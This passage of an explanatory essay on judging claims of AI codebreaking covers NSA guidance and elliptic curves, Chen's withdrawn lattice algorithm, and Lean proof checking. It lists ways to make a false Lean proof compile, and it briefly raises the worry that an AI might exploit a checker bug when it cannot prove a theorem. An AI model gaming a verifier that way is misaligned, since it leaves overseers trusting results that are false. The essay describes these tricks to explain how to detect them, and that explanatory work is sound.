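The NSA would not name the affected ciphers, but it published technical guidance along with its warning. It told operators to list the algorithms they use and to look especially for any outside its two approved suites. Its examples were:

- DSA, an old signature scheme
- elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, two large ones
- EdDSA, a family of signatures that mostly use Curve25519
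- outdated versions of Diffie-Hellman, an early method of agreeing on keys
- pairing-based cryptography, a specialised use of elliptic curves

RSA was not among them. For systems that could not yet switch to post-quantum signatures, the NSA suggested using at least 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 for the master keys that certify other keys. It accepted 2,048-bit RSA for some older equipment.

Valsorda looked for what the flagged algorithms had in common. DSA and the outdated Diffie-Hellman versions have nearly vanished from the internet, so they could hardly have caused such alarm. The other important ones are P-256, Curve25519 and pairing-based systems, most of which rely on a group of about 2^256 elements for their security. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

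The appearance of P-256 on the NSA's list is, on its own, very weak evidence of a new attack. As Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds*, the NSA did not say that anyone had broken or weakened the algorithms on the list. It had not approved any of them for national security systems in the first place, so an employee who simply copied out the unapproved algorithms would have included P-256 too.

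The NSA's treatment of RSA is better evidence. RSA with 2,048-bit keys also falls short of the agency's usual minimum, and by standard estimates it has about 112 bits of security, compared with 128 for P-256. An agency that knew of no new attack would have little reason to tolerate the weaker of the two while telling people to search for uses of the stronger. The reason may be mundane, such as old equipment that supports only RSA, but the choice is easier to understand if the NSA had learned something about elliptic curves.

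Valsorda also noticed that the NSA now allowed a hybrid key exchange, which combines ML-KEM with Curve25519 and remains secure as long as either one does. The NSA had previously recommended against hybrids. He took the change as a sign of great haste, since this hybrid is the most widely available post-quantum option. The change is evidence of urgency, but it hardly helps to identify the weak cipher.

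Valsorda also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a better quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without better quantum computers, and the NSA mentioned none. This inference is weaker. A quantum attack that needed a much smaller machine than expected could worry an agency that must protect secrets for 75 years, and cryptographers already expect quantum computers to break 256-bit curves before RSA-2048. But moving from P-256 to P-384 would delay a quantum attack only briefly, so the NSA's choice of that stopgap favours Valsorda's view.

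Bellovin reached the same conclusion about elliptic curves a day later. But he was working from Valsorda's analysis, which he called the best he had seen, so the two should not count as independent experts. He also inferred that, since the NSA still accepts RSA, AI has probably made no progress on factoring, unless it has proved that factoring is hard. Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256. Google may have known more than the public did, but both companies could also have acted on the NSA's guidance alone.

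### Confirmation without a name

Also on 3 December, the *Financial Times* reported that private findings at OpenAI and Anthropic had prompted the NSA's warning. The newspaper had spoken to Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which the NSA had briefed. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying, "That discovery is new, and that discovery is valid." He added that it posed no immediate threat. The NCSC also told the newspaper that the discovery concerned algorithms in current use, not the lattice systems in Anthropic's papers. According to the cryptocurrency news site Bloomingbit, the *Financial Times* also reported that the research had not broken RSA-2048.

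Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December that the government had been referring to weaknesses that their researchers had found separately. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, which rules out a software bug, and were unrelated to the lattice papers. They did not say whether both companies had found the same one. Their reassurance went slightly further than the government's, because they wrote that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public" without the qualifier "widespread". That seems to exclude an attack that a few organisations could use against ordinary people today, though perhaps not one against a foreign ministry.

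These statements support Valsorda's conclusion much more strongly than the guidance alone did. The companies ruled out NIST's post-quantum standards. They also said that the new standards use different mathematics without the same weaknesses. This points to the public-key systems those standards replace, since switching to ML-KEM would not repair AES. If RSA-2048 is also safe, that leaves elliptic curves, the only other public-key systems in wide use, although an attack might weaken RSA without breaking it. On 6 December, a weakness in 256-bit curves was by far the most likely explanation, but it was still an inference because nobody with access to the findings had publicly confirmed it. It was also unclear how severe the weakness might be. The unconfirmed drop to 85 bits that Cook relayed would be consistent with everything the agencies said.

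The six confirmations, from the NSA, its two partner agencies, the NCSC and the two companies, were not independent. The US agencies made their assessment in consultation with the companies, the companies consulted the government on what to disclose and when, and the NSA briefed the British. The confirmation is still convincing because two of these bodies employ expert codebreakers and would look foolish if the discovery turned out to be unfounded.

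The companies' conduct is also some evidence. In June an executive order gave US agencies until 2030 to protect the keys of their most important systems, and until 2035 to finish the whole migration. The companies' own deadline of mid-2027 is far earlier and will be expensive and disruptive to meet. The NSA reportedly also asked both companies to pause their cryptographic research.

Bitcoin holders had more cause than most people to worry, because they authorise payments with elliptic-curve signatures. A price ticker on CoinLab's *Aaronson says AI labs likely hold cryptography breakthroughs* (2026) showed bitcoin at about $60,750 around 29 November. By 4 December it had fallen below $50,000. Bloomberg attributed the slide to encryption fears, and Lefkowitz (2026), in *Don’t Panic!*, listed it among the signs of general alarm. On 5 December the price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700,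 then lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Traders had money at stake, but as far as anyone knows they were reading the same public statements as everyone else, so the fall of almost 30% in a week added no evidence that anyone had broken the encryption.

False claims continued to circulate after the real one had official backing. On 4 December Martin Shkreli, a former drug company executive, pretended that someone had proved P=BQP. That would mean ordinary computers can efficiently solve every problem that quantum computers can, including those behind RSA and elliptic curves. Mark Chen of OpenAI flatly denied it. Denials like this are useful, but if a company with something to hide denied every false rumour, outsiders would learn to read "no comment" as "yes". Such a company therefore has a reason to stay silent about false rumours too, which may help to explain why the RSA-2048 story lasted as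 long as it did.

### How the witnesses did

First-hand access was a much better guide than fame to who was right. On 30 November, an official could have checked for it by asking people whether they had seen the work and, if not, whether their source had. Aaronson had already answered the first question in public. Musk had not, and his "a few people" could have meant engineers at the laboratory or friends who had read the same anonymous post.

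Specific claims are usually more useful than vague ones because they can turn out wrong in more ways, but anyone can invent a specific detail that nobody can check. The most specific rumour of November, about RSA-2048, was the one that failed, while Aaronson's vague remark about "one or more bombshells" came true. He deserves some credit, but not much, because almost any substantial result in codebreaking would have proved him right.

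Nearly everyone involved had an interest. Anthropic and OpenAI look more impressive if their models can find what human cryptographers missed. The NSA already wanted faster migration and now had a new argument for it. But an intelligence agency also has a motive to keep quiet about a weakness it could exploit, so its warning is stronger evidence than one from a company that sells replacement software. The critics had interests too, as Aaronson's quantum investor showed.

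People who put their names to a claim have something to lose if it proves wrong. Aaronson received abuse for his posts even though they were largely accurate, while the anonymous posters faced no consequences for theirs. It also helps to track how a claim changes. Aaronson's became narrower as people questioned him. Musk's also became narrower after he issued his own warning early on 3 December. A day later, according to Mowshowitz, he wrote that there was "no immediate risk". The NSA's claim, however, was quickly exaggerated by a headline writer.

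The table lists how the main claims stood on 6 December.

| Claim | Basis | Standing on 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories hold unpublished codebreaking results (Aaronson, 25 November) | Sources he trusted | Confirmed |
| A theoretical breakthrough is coming that endangers nothing in use (Aaronson, 27 November) | Specific information | Confirmed on 30 November |
| A laboratory can break RSA-2048 (anonymous posts, Musk) | Hearsay | No evidence, and a press report against it |
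| The scare is only hype (Recht, Bode) | The lattice papers and the state of quantum computing | Right about the papers, wrong about the rest |
| 256-bit elliptic curves are broken or much weaker (Valsorda) | Inference from NSA guidance | Probable, but unconfirmed |
| The NSA says laboratories have "broken" major protocols (Tangermann's headline) | The NSA press release | Overstated |

Those who tried to calm people after 2 December did better than the debunkers of 1 December, though some chose their words badly. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported experts' view that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. That was true of the published evidence, but a hurried reader could have missed that the government had just confirmed a discovery and was withholding the details. Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026),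 in *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You*, came closer to the right message. They called the news a big deal but not the end of the world, and told ordinary users to keep their software up to date.

### The Q* rumour of 2023

A similar rumour went round in November 2023, just after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery, and that some staff saw promise in a project called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems. An anonymous letter, supposedly leaked from the company, then appeared online. Its writer claimed that an OpenAI system had recovered messages encrypted using AES with a 192-bit key, by a method the researchers did not fully understand. People soon attached the claim to Q*.

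The letter was more specific than anything Aaronson wrote three years later, but it failed almost every other test. Nobody signed it, no second source supported it, and it contained no decrypted message that an outsider could check. Its credibility came from the Reuters story, which was about elementary mathematics, not ciphers. OpenAI's models had a far weaker record in 2023, when solving school problems was news, so the claim should have seemed much less likely at the outset than a similar claim in 2026. No government changed its advice on AES afterwards, and nobody has produced the attack.

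## Expert reading of a written argument

The Q* letter gave outsiders nothing to examine. Once a claimant publishes a method, specialists can look for a mistake in it. A thorough check of a long paper can take weeks, so they rarely read every line before deciding whether the paper deserves one. If it does, they look for the key step, where the argument achieves something that earlier attempts could not. They try the method on cases where they already know the answer and ask whether the same reasoning would also prove something false. When they get stuck, they write to the author, who may explain the step, repair it or withdraw the claim.

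A paper from April 2024 went through most of this in public, in eight days.

### Chen's quantum algorithm

*Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, which the Tsinghua University cryptographer Yilei Chen posted on 10 April 2024, described a fast quantum algorithm for learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving the noisy linear equations behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The equations have *n* secret unknowns, and the arithmetic wraps around at a number *q*, as hours wrap around at 12. The larger *q* is compared with the errors, the easier the unknowns are to recover.

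Chen claimed that when *q* is large enough, the number of steps a quantum computer needs to solve LWE grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Combined with an earlier theorem by Oded Regev, who introduced LWE, this implied that a quantum computer could quickly estimate the length of the shortest nonzero vector in any *n*-dimensional lattice to within a factor of about *n*^4.5. Earlier fast algorithms guaranteed only a factor that grows almost exponentially with *n*.

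The algorithm did not break the standards that NIST was about to publish. Kyber, the design behind ML-KEM, uses *q* = 3,329. Chen noted that with errors as small as Kyber's, the algorithm would work only if *q* were at least about *n*², which is roughly 262,000 for the smallest version. Dilithium, the design behind ML-DSA, looked more vulnerable. In a thread started the same day on NIST's public mailing list (D P, 2024), Danilo Gligoroski pointed out that Dilithium's *q* of 8,380,417 exceeds *n*² in every version. Yunlei Zhao replied that Chen's condition also contains unstated constants and logarithmic factors, which kept Dilithium out of the algorithm's reach. Divesh Aggarwal thought they should first check whether the paper was correct. If it was, he expected follow-up work to break most lattice schemes, even those the current algorithm could not.

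Aaronson (2024), in *That IACR preprint*, also thought a correct result would leave the lattice systems in a precarious position, with few good candidates to replace them. He took Chen's paper seriously partly because Chen was a serious researcher in the field. Chen had also stated plainly what his algorithm could not do, and no known theorem ruled out his result. Dan Simon, whose quantum algorithm came before Shor's, commented on Aaronson's blog that he had expected something like this for years because the obstacles never seemed fundamental to him.

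### Eight days of checking

Aaronson asked the leading experts on quantum algorithms for lattices, and none was ready to give a verdict on Chen's nine-step procedure. It used several unfamiliar tools, and Aaronson could not get even a rough idea of why it should work. Few people knew enough about both lattices and quantum computing to judge it. The cryptographer Matthew Green, who wrote *A quick post on Chen's algorithm* (2024), said he was an expert in neither. Hans Heum, who works between the two fields, opened an online chat group to bring experts from both together. It had 400 members within two days, ten times what he had expected.

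Experts had to judge the quantum algorithm by reading the written argument, because no existing quantum computer could run it. In *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*, Schneier (2024) advised being suspicious of any claim about a quantum algorithm's speed until someone could code and test it.

Readers soon found faults, but not the fatal one. Omri Shmueli noticed that Chen needed a set of numbers below about log *n* with no common factors, and that not enough such numbers exist. Chen replied that this was not really an issue. The cryptographer Nigel Smart ran into trouble with the same set on 16 April, and by the next day Chen had given him two ways around it.

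Smart's notes, *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE*, show how much an assessment can change in two days. On 15 April he worked from Chen's main theorem alone and concluded that the attack should apply to BGV, a system for computing on encrypted data. He then read the section that sets the parameters. With errors as small as those in Kyber, Dilithium and BGV, the attack would need at least hundreds of millions of equations, but a real public key supplies only about as many equations as unknowns. By 17 April he thought the attack would not apply to any of the three, even if it was correct.

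Other readers asked what else the method should prove. Greg Kuperberg, who devised a well-known quantum algorithm for the closely related dihedral problem, thought such a large advance might well lead to progress on that problem too. Chen had explained why it did not, and the explanation made Kuperberg wonder.

On 18 April, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently told Chen about an error in Step 9. Chen posted a note saying that he did not know how to fix it. He withdrew the claim but left the paper up in the hope that others could use its ideas. Chen had the most to lose, so once he agreed that the argument failed, nobody needed to weigh the experts' opinions.

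### The error in Step 9

Each run of Chen's nine steps was meant to produce one exact equation in the secret numbers. After about *n* runs, ordinary algebra would recover the numbers. The attacker starts with noisy equations, so the argument depends on the steps that remove the noise. Jaques (2024), in *Notes on eprint 2024/555*, worked through simplified versions of the opening steps and found that they only turn noisy equations into other noisy equations. The later steps did not pass his "sniff test" because he could not see how they would extract enough information. He wrote this three days after the error became public, but a reader who had reasoned this way on 10 April would have checked the later steps first.

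By Step 9, the quantum computer holds, in many combinations at once, a list of numbers that all depend on one hidden counter. A toy version has two dials driven by that counter, the first with three positions and the second with five, so the pair takes 15 ticks to return to its starting point. Chen needed a first dial with 15 positions that moved in step with the second, so that each reading of the first went with exactly one reading of the second. That link would have supplied the exact equation.

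Chen tried to get the larger dial with domain extension, a trick that lays copies of a repeating pattern end to end. The pseudonymous blogger valentinpi (2024) explains it in notes on the paper. Position 1 on the small dial becomes positions 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13 on the large one, all at once. Chen's formula for the result would be right if the second dial also returned to the same place every three ticks, but it does not. The stretched dial can therefore show any of its 15 positions alongside any of the second dial's five, for 75 combinations. Chen wrote down only 15, as if the large dial had been counting ticks from the start. With all 75 present, reading the first dial gives no information about the second, so the method produces no exact equation.

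Chen knew that the trick worked only if the pattern repeated properly. He called this check crucial and gave two arguments that his case passed it. He also described how the trick fails on the dihedral problem and explained why he thought he had avoided that failure. The second argument was a weak safeguard because he had already misread the pattern. The paper included computer-drawn pictures of a tiny two-dimensional example for Steps 1 to 8, but none for Step 9. A reviewer would have done well to ask Chen for the missing picture.

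Cryptographers disagreed about what the failure meant. Craig Gentry, who built the first system for arbitrary computation on encrypted data, thought that a failed attack changes nothing. Schneier (2024), in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, sided with Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, who took the episode more seriously. Schneier's reason was that researchers have spent decades attacking lattices with ordinary computers but much less time looking for quantum attacks. He has a point, because although the withdrawal removed one reason to doubt lattice cryptography, the episode also showed how much about quantum attacks on lattices was still unexplored. Jaques thought Chen's new tools might still give a correct but weaker result, but did not expect anyone to develop them into an attack on Kyber or Dilithium.

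### Why some verdicts take a day and others take years

An earlier claim of a quantum attack on lattices stood for about a day. Eldar and Shor (2016), in *An Efficient Quantum Algorithm for a Variant of the Closest Lattice-Vector Problem*, described a fast way to tell whether a point lies extremely close to a lattice or only very close. The distances were far too small to threaten any cipher, but Shor had previously shown how to break RSA with a quantum computer. The paper is dated 22 November. The next day, while Bernstein (2016) was comparing the theorem with the assumptions behind LWE in *gapBDD broken with poly approx factors?*, Regev and Eldar found a flaw. Regev (2016) announced it on a cryptanalysis mailing list and wrote that he did not see how to salvage anything.

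Eldar and Shor relied on a statement that nearly all of a certain wave lies close to its centre. For *n* = 100, they said about one part in a million of it lies beyond a distance of 10,000. In fact, about one part in a thousand lies beyond 1,000,000.

Eldar and Shor had said where the difficulty lay, which helped readers find the error. Researchers had wanted to use the same final test for years but could not prepare the quantum state it required, so a reader could go straight to how Eldar and Shor prepared theirs. Anyone with the right training could also check the faulty statement without following the rest of the paper. Regev knew the difficulty from his own work, and one of the authors was helping him look for errors.

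Six weeks later, Eldar (2017) reported in *Status of our algorithm* that the simplified algorithm did not use quantum effects, and that for some inputs its answer did not depend on the input. Trying easy cases can expose that sort of failure. Comparing a quantum algorithm with what ordinary computers can do is worthwhile even when the proof is sound. Eldar and Sean Hallgren published another quantum lattice algorithm in 2022, and *Quantum and Classical Algorithms for Bounded Distance Decoding* (2022) gives a classical counterpart to it.

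It took years to settle whether the XSL attack on AES worked. In 2002 Nicolas Courtois and Josef Pieprzyk wrote the problem of finding a 128-bit AES key as a system of 8,000 quadratic equations in 1,600 unknowns, and proposed a way to solve such systems. Their method treats every product of unknowns as a new unknown, then multiplies the equations by further products to create more equations, until there are enough to solve the system as linear equations. It works only if enough of the new equations add information the others don't contain. Courtois and Pieprzyk estimated how many would, but did not prove their estimate. Don Coppersmith, who had helped design AES's predecessor, objected that they had counted redundant equations.

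Neither side could settle this by experiment, because the full attack was far too large to run and results on a miniature cipher might not carry over to the real one. In 2005 Carlos Cid and Gaëtan Leurent published strong evidence that the method, as proposed, would not solve the AES equations efficiently. Chen's error was quicker to establish because he had offered a proof, which a single false step was enough to defeat. Critics of a heuristic argument have no such step to find, so they have to show that the guess is wrong. With some claims, readers can skip the argument and ask for a result, as they did when Claus Schnorr announced a fast factoring method in 2021.

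### An AI proof that held up

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. He had asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians believed that a suitably scaled square grid was essentially the best arrangement, so the maximum number of pairs would grow only slightly faster than *n*. The model found an infinite family of arrangements that beat the grid by a fixed power of *n*.

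OpenAI gave several mathematicians early access to the result, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026). Nine of them checked the proof and rewrote it. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, presents a "short, digested, human-verified version" of only a few pages and traces the proof's main ideas to earlier work in number theory. The rewriting is a strong check because people can accept a long argument without understanding it, but can hardly condense it and trace its ideas unless they do.

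Scientific American reported in *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that OpenAI solicited the companion paper, so the company helped choose the referees for its own claim. That matters much less than it would if the nine mathematicians had only issued a statement, because they signed and published a proof that any other mathematician can check.

| Argument | Made public | Verdict | Time to verdict |
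|---|---|---|---|
| Eldar and Shor's lattice algorithm | 22 November 2016 | Wrong | About a day |
| Chen's lattice algorithm | 10 April 2024 | Wrong | Eight days |
| XSL attack on AES | 2002 | Disputed at once, strong evidence against it in 2005 | About three years |
| Unit distance disproof | May 2026 | Correct | Checked before the announcement |

The last row leaves out the time the mathematicians spent privately reviewing the work before the announcement. Anthropic's 2026 lattice papers also had private review. This kind of review avoids a week like the one after Chen's paper, provided the reviewers are free to reject the claim publicly.

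### Ten warning signs

Specialists cannot give every paper this much attention. Aaronson's *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* offers a quick filter based only on the text, regardless of who wrote it. The table applies his signs to Chen's paper, and the last column assesses how well each would work on a paper written by an AI system.

| Sign | Chen's paper | Use on an AI-written paper |
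|---|---|---|
| 1. The authors don't use TeX, the standard typesetting system for mathematics | Absent | None, since any model can write TeX |
| 2. They don't understand the question | Absent | Some, though a model may state the question well and still fail to answer it |
| 3. The method seems to prove something much stronger, perhaps false, and they don't discuss it | Chen discussed it, but Kuperberg still wondered | Good |
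| 4. It conflicts with a known impossibility result they don't mention | Absent | Good |
| 5. They switch to vague wording by the end | Absent | Little |
| 6. The paper plunges into technicalities without a new idea | Partly: it had new ideas, but Aaronson could not see how they worked | Some, though a correct machine proof may look the same |
| 7–9. It ignores earlier work, pads with standard material or dwells on grand consequences | Absent | Little, since a model can easily avoid all three |
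| 10. The techniques seem too weak for the problem | Jaques thought so of the later steps | Good, but only an expert can judge |

Aaronson estimated that the first sign alone catches at least 60% of wrong breakthrough claims, but it would have caught none of the cases here. Eldar and Shor's paper would have passed nearly every test, because the list is best at catching amateurs and experts made these mistakes. Aaronson warned that a paper can pass all ten tests and still be wrong, and that someone eventually has to read it.

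Chen's paper came closest to showing the signs that concern the mathematics. Those are also the most useful signs for AI-written papers, where presentation is a poor guide. Chen's careful remarks about what he had not broken were modest evidence in his favour, since they suggested that he had thought hard about the limits of his method, but a language model can produce similar remarks whether or not it has found anything. Readers can also make the reverse mistake of dismissing a correct proof. Alon and colleagues attribute the ideas in the unit distance proof to earlier mathematicians "at least in retrospect", so the connection may not have been obvious at first, and a hasty reader could have dismissed the proof for seeming to have no roots in earlier work.

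### Too few readers

Few people could have found the error in Step 9 of Chen's paper, and they had other work to do. They read it because such papers are rare. If AI systems produce plausible attacks every week, most will not get that attention, and a wrong one could go unrefuted for months.

Arguments produced by AI may also be harder to read. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine who checked the unit distance proof, told Scientific American that AI systems "can play for longer and in more treacherous waters than mathematicians without getting overwhelmed". Having a computer check each step, in a language such as Lean, can spare readers much of the work. Without such a check, it seems reasonable to expect a laboratory that wants governments to act on a long argument to supply a version that specialists can follow and to say which step is new.

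People waiting for expert readers to respond easily mistake silence for approval. Suppose five qualified people are reading a paper, and each has a 20% chance of finding a fatal error within a week if there is one. The chance that all five miss it is about 33%, so a week of silence only about triples the odds that the paper is right. If one person is reading, the odds improve by a quarter, and if nobody is, they don't change.

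Small repairs can create the same false comfort. By 17 April 2024 Chen had dealt with objections from two capable readers. Both objections concerned the choice of parameters and left Step 9 untested, but dealing with them might have made the paper look sturdier. An official who hears that nobody has found a mistake should ask who has checked the paper and how far they have got.

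## Proofs checked by computer

A proof checker is a program that tests every step of an argument against the rules of logic, so there is no doubt about how much has been checked. The author must first write the argument in a formal language that leaves no gaps for the reader to fill. If Yilei Chen had written out his lattice algorithm this way in 2024, he would have had to prove that his pattern repeated as Step 9 required. It didn't, so he would have got stuck there. But writing the formal version would probably have taken him far longer than the eight days human readers needed to find the error.

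That labour used to limit formal proof to a few theorems. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) recalls that people spent about 20 work-years on the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long.

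### What the checker does

Most mathematicians who write formal proofs use Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. A Lean file contains definitions, the exact statement of a theorem, and a proof.

A long formal proof consists of a huge number of steps about as small as the ones that prove 2 + 2 = 4. The natural numbers start at 0, and each one has a next number. Two rules define addition: *a* + 0 is *a*, and *a* plus the number after *b* is the number after *a* + *b*. The second rule makes 2 + 2 the number after 2 + 1, and 2 + 1 the number after 2 + 0. The first rule makes 2 + 0 equal to 2, so counting on twice from 2 gives 4.

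A small program called the kernel checks these proofs. It tests only the finished steps, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof, or how. Authors can build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems that the kernel has already accepted.

When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, two blue ticks appear beside the theorem. According to the Lean reference manual, the ticks mean that the statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three axioms. The ticks are not evidence that the formal statement means what its author intended.

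### Proving that 2 + 2 = 5

In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny wrote small Lean files that appear to prove 2 + 2 = 5. One of them contains no logical error. It uses a number system whose only number is 0, so "2" and "5" are both names for 0. The statement therefore means 0 + 0 = 0, which is true, and every checker accepts it.

All of Sonny's files compile without errors. The table shows what exposes the trick in each.

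| Trick | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Leave a gap in the proof, marked with Lean's placeholder "sorry" | A warning, and the list of axioms the proof uses |
| Add 2 + 2 = 5 as an axiom | The list of axioms |
| Switch off the kernel with a debugging option | Running the stored proof through a checker again |
| Use a number system containing only 0 | Reading the statement |
| Change the meaning of the plus sign | Reading the definitions |
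| Define "prime" so that 1 counts as prime | Reading the definitions |

Automatic checks catch the first three tricks, but someone has to read the file to catch the others.

Honest authors make the same kind of mistake. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The formal version is false because it allows any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

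A mistake that makes a formal theorem false would soon be noticed, because nobody could prove the theorem. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. Lean would accept a proof that anyone who finds an even prime above 2 can factor every RSA key, because there is no such prime. The lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* calls such statements vacuous and also describes formal theorems that are weaker than the mathematician claims.

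Reading the statement can take a lot of work. The AI company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means, and Xena's blogger had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the list's exceptional groups. The best evidence that they are right is that the computer accepted the proof, because if Axiom had defined one of the groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. However, an accepted proof doesn't rule out the possibility that the statement is vacuous.

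### Extra axioms and faulty checkers

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits produced a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem a few lines long. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that Lean had two ways to work out the result of cutting a piece from a text. For one absurd request, one gave an empty text and the other gave the whole original. The company used both answers to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, which is a contradiction, and any statement follows from a contradiction.

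The trick relied on an option that accepts the output of compiled code as an axiom, not on a fault in the kernel. The list of axioms behind the proof therefore had a fourth entry besides the usual three, which anyone who printed the list in Lean would have seen. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* includes this check in its guidelines, along with the more basic check that the build compiles the file containing the main theorem.

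Bugs in the kernel itself are more worrying because they need not leave such a trace. They were rare for years, but in 2026 AI models became very good at finding them, and reports of them briefly spiked (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). People began to worry that an AI system told to prove a hard theorem might look for a bug to exploit instead. Breitner has not seen an AI system do this unless asked to.

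One remedy is to run the same proof through several checkers written by different people, since they are unlikely to share a bug. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now comes with four additional checkers, called kernels. Under Breitner's supervision, Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. That guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent and that the compiler works correctly. To guard against compiler bugs, Breitner used AI to produce a second version in another programming language.

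The reasoning is partly circular, because the official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. Even so, a false theorem would have to get past several programs written in different languages, which seems unlikely to happen by accident. A mistake is now more likely to be in the formal statement than in the kernel.

### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model, sorted into 372 results. Only about 45% of the papers came with any Lean code, though OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to release further formal proofs as it obtained them.

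By 12 November, three of roughly 400 papers had been withdrawn because of a sign error. That is a small number, though few people had read the others closely. None of the three had Lean code. A checker would have caught the error, because a wrong sign makes a step fail.

Lean code in the same folder as a paper doesn't guarantee that the checker has tested the main result. Xena counted 290 theorems with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had claimed only that the code went with the paper.

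The release also contained a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a Lean certificate. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, no practical method can improve even slightly on the approximate answers a standard method gives. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked towards a proof for many years. Her husband, Scott Aaronson, quotes her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She wrote that the paper was like "something written by someone who's on psychedelics" and that nobody could read it without help from an AI. She found many of the citations irrelevant, and the paper relied on earlier work without explaining how it got round known impossibility results.

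Failing to address known impossibility results is one of Aaronson's ten signs that a claimed breakthrough is wrong. A busy expert using his list would have had good reason to put the paper aside, and would have missed a correct proof of one of the field's main conjectures. When a formal proof exists, bad writing is no longer evidence against the result.

Poor writing still makes a result hard to use. A blogger quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on the social network Mathstodon found most or all of OpenAI's papers hard to read, even for experts. The blogger added that someone had asked Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and got one.

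### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who worked on the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. The people who maintain Lean and its library certified it the next day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes their procedure, which dealt with each of the weaknesses above.

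The volunteers began with the statement of the hypothesis, which Alpöge had taken from Mathlib rather than writing it himself. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis the year before, when nobody had a proof to fit it to, and experts in both Lean and number theory had vetted the one in Mathlib. The volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that it was exactly what Alpöge had proved.

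Dozens of people compiled the code. Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the main theorems used only the three standard axioms. Alpöge's version of Lean still had the flaw that Trail of Bits had found, but exploiting it in the same way would have added a fourth axiom to the list. Sutherland also checked that the Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte, so nobody had changed Mathlib's definitions.

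Several checkers then accepted the whole proof. The volunteers ran them on an inert copy because a Lean file is a program, and a malicious one could in theory interfere with the machine that checks it. *Math Goes First* (Hutchison, 2026) reports that as of 5 December nobody, including Alpöge, could explain in readable form why the proof works.

### The statements of Anthropic's lattice papers

Anthropic also published Lean versions of the proofs in its November papers on lattice cryptography. Lean confirmed that the proofs establish the formal statements. But Martin reports that, by Anthropic's account, only AI models had compared those statements with the papers.

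The volunteers who checked the Riemann proof could rely on a statement that others had already written. Famous open problems often have one, but a new attack on a cipher usually doesn't, so whoever formalises the attack must also write the statement. It has to define the lattice problem, what counts as one operation, and how often the attack must succeed. If the definition of an operation accidentally allowed a very long calculation to count as a single step, the attack would appear to need far less computation than it does, even if the proof were flawless.

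AI models may be good at spotting such slips, and using several to check is better than using none. But their checks are not independent if the same model or a closely related one wrote the statement, because a model that misread the paper once may misread it the same way again. A cryptographer who compares the definitions with the paper provides a more independent check. This takes much less work than refereeing the proof, because the cryptographer only has to check the statement and the definitions it depends on.

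### What a checked theorem settles

Mathematicians used to accept a theorem because enough of them had understood its proof. Now a computer can settle a claim in a day by checking its proof, before anyone understands it. Such a check would have spared cryptographers much of the uncertainty over Chen's paper.

Officials will still want experts to understand the proof, because experts who know why an attack works can judge whether someone is likely to improve it or extend it to other ciphers. A checker's acceptance doesn't help with either question. An attack may also work without a proof. The XSL attack on AES rested on an estimate, which a proof checker can't test until someone turns it into a theorem. An official who insisted on a Lean certificate before taking any attack seriously could miss a real one.

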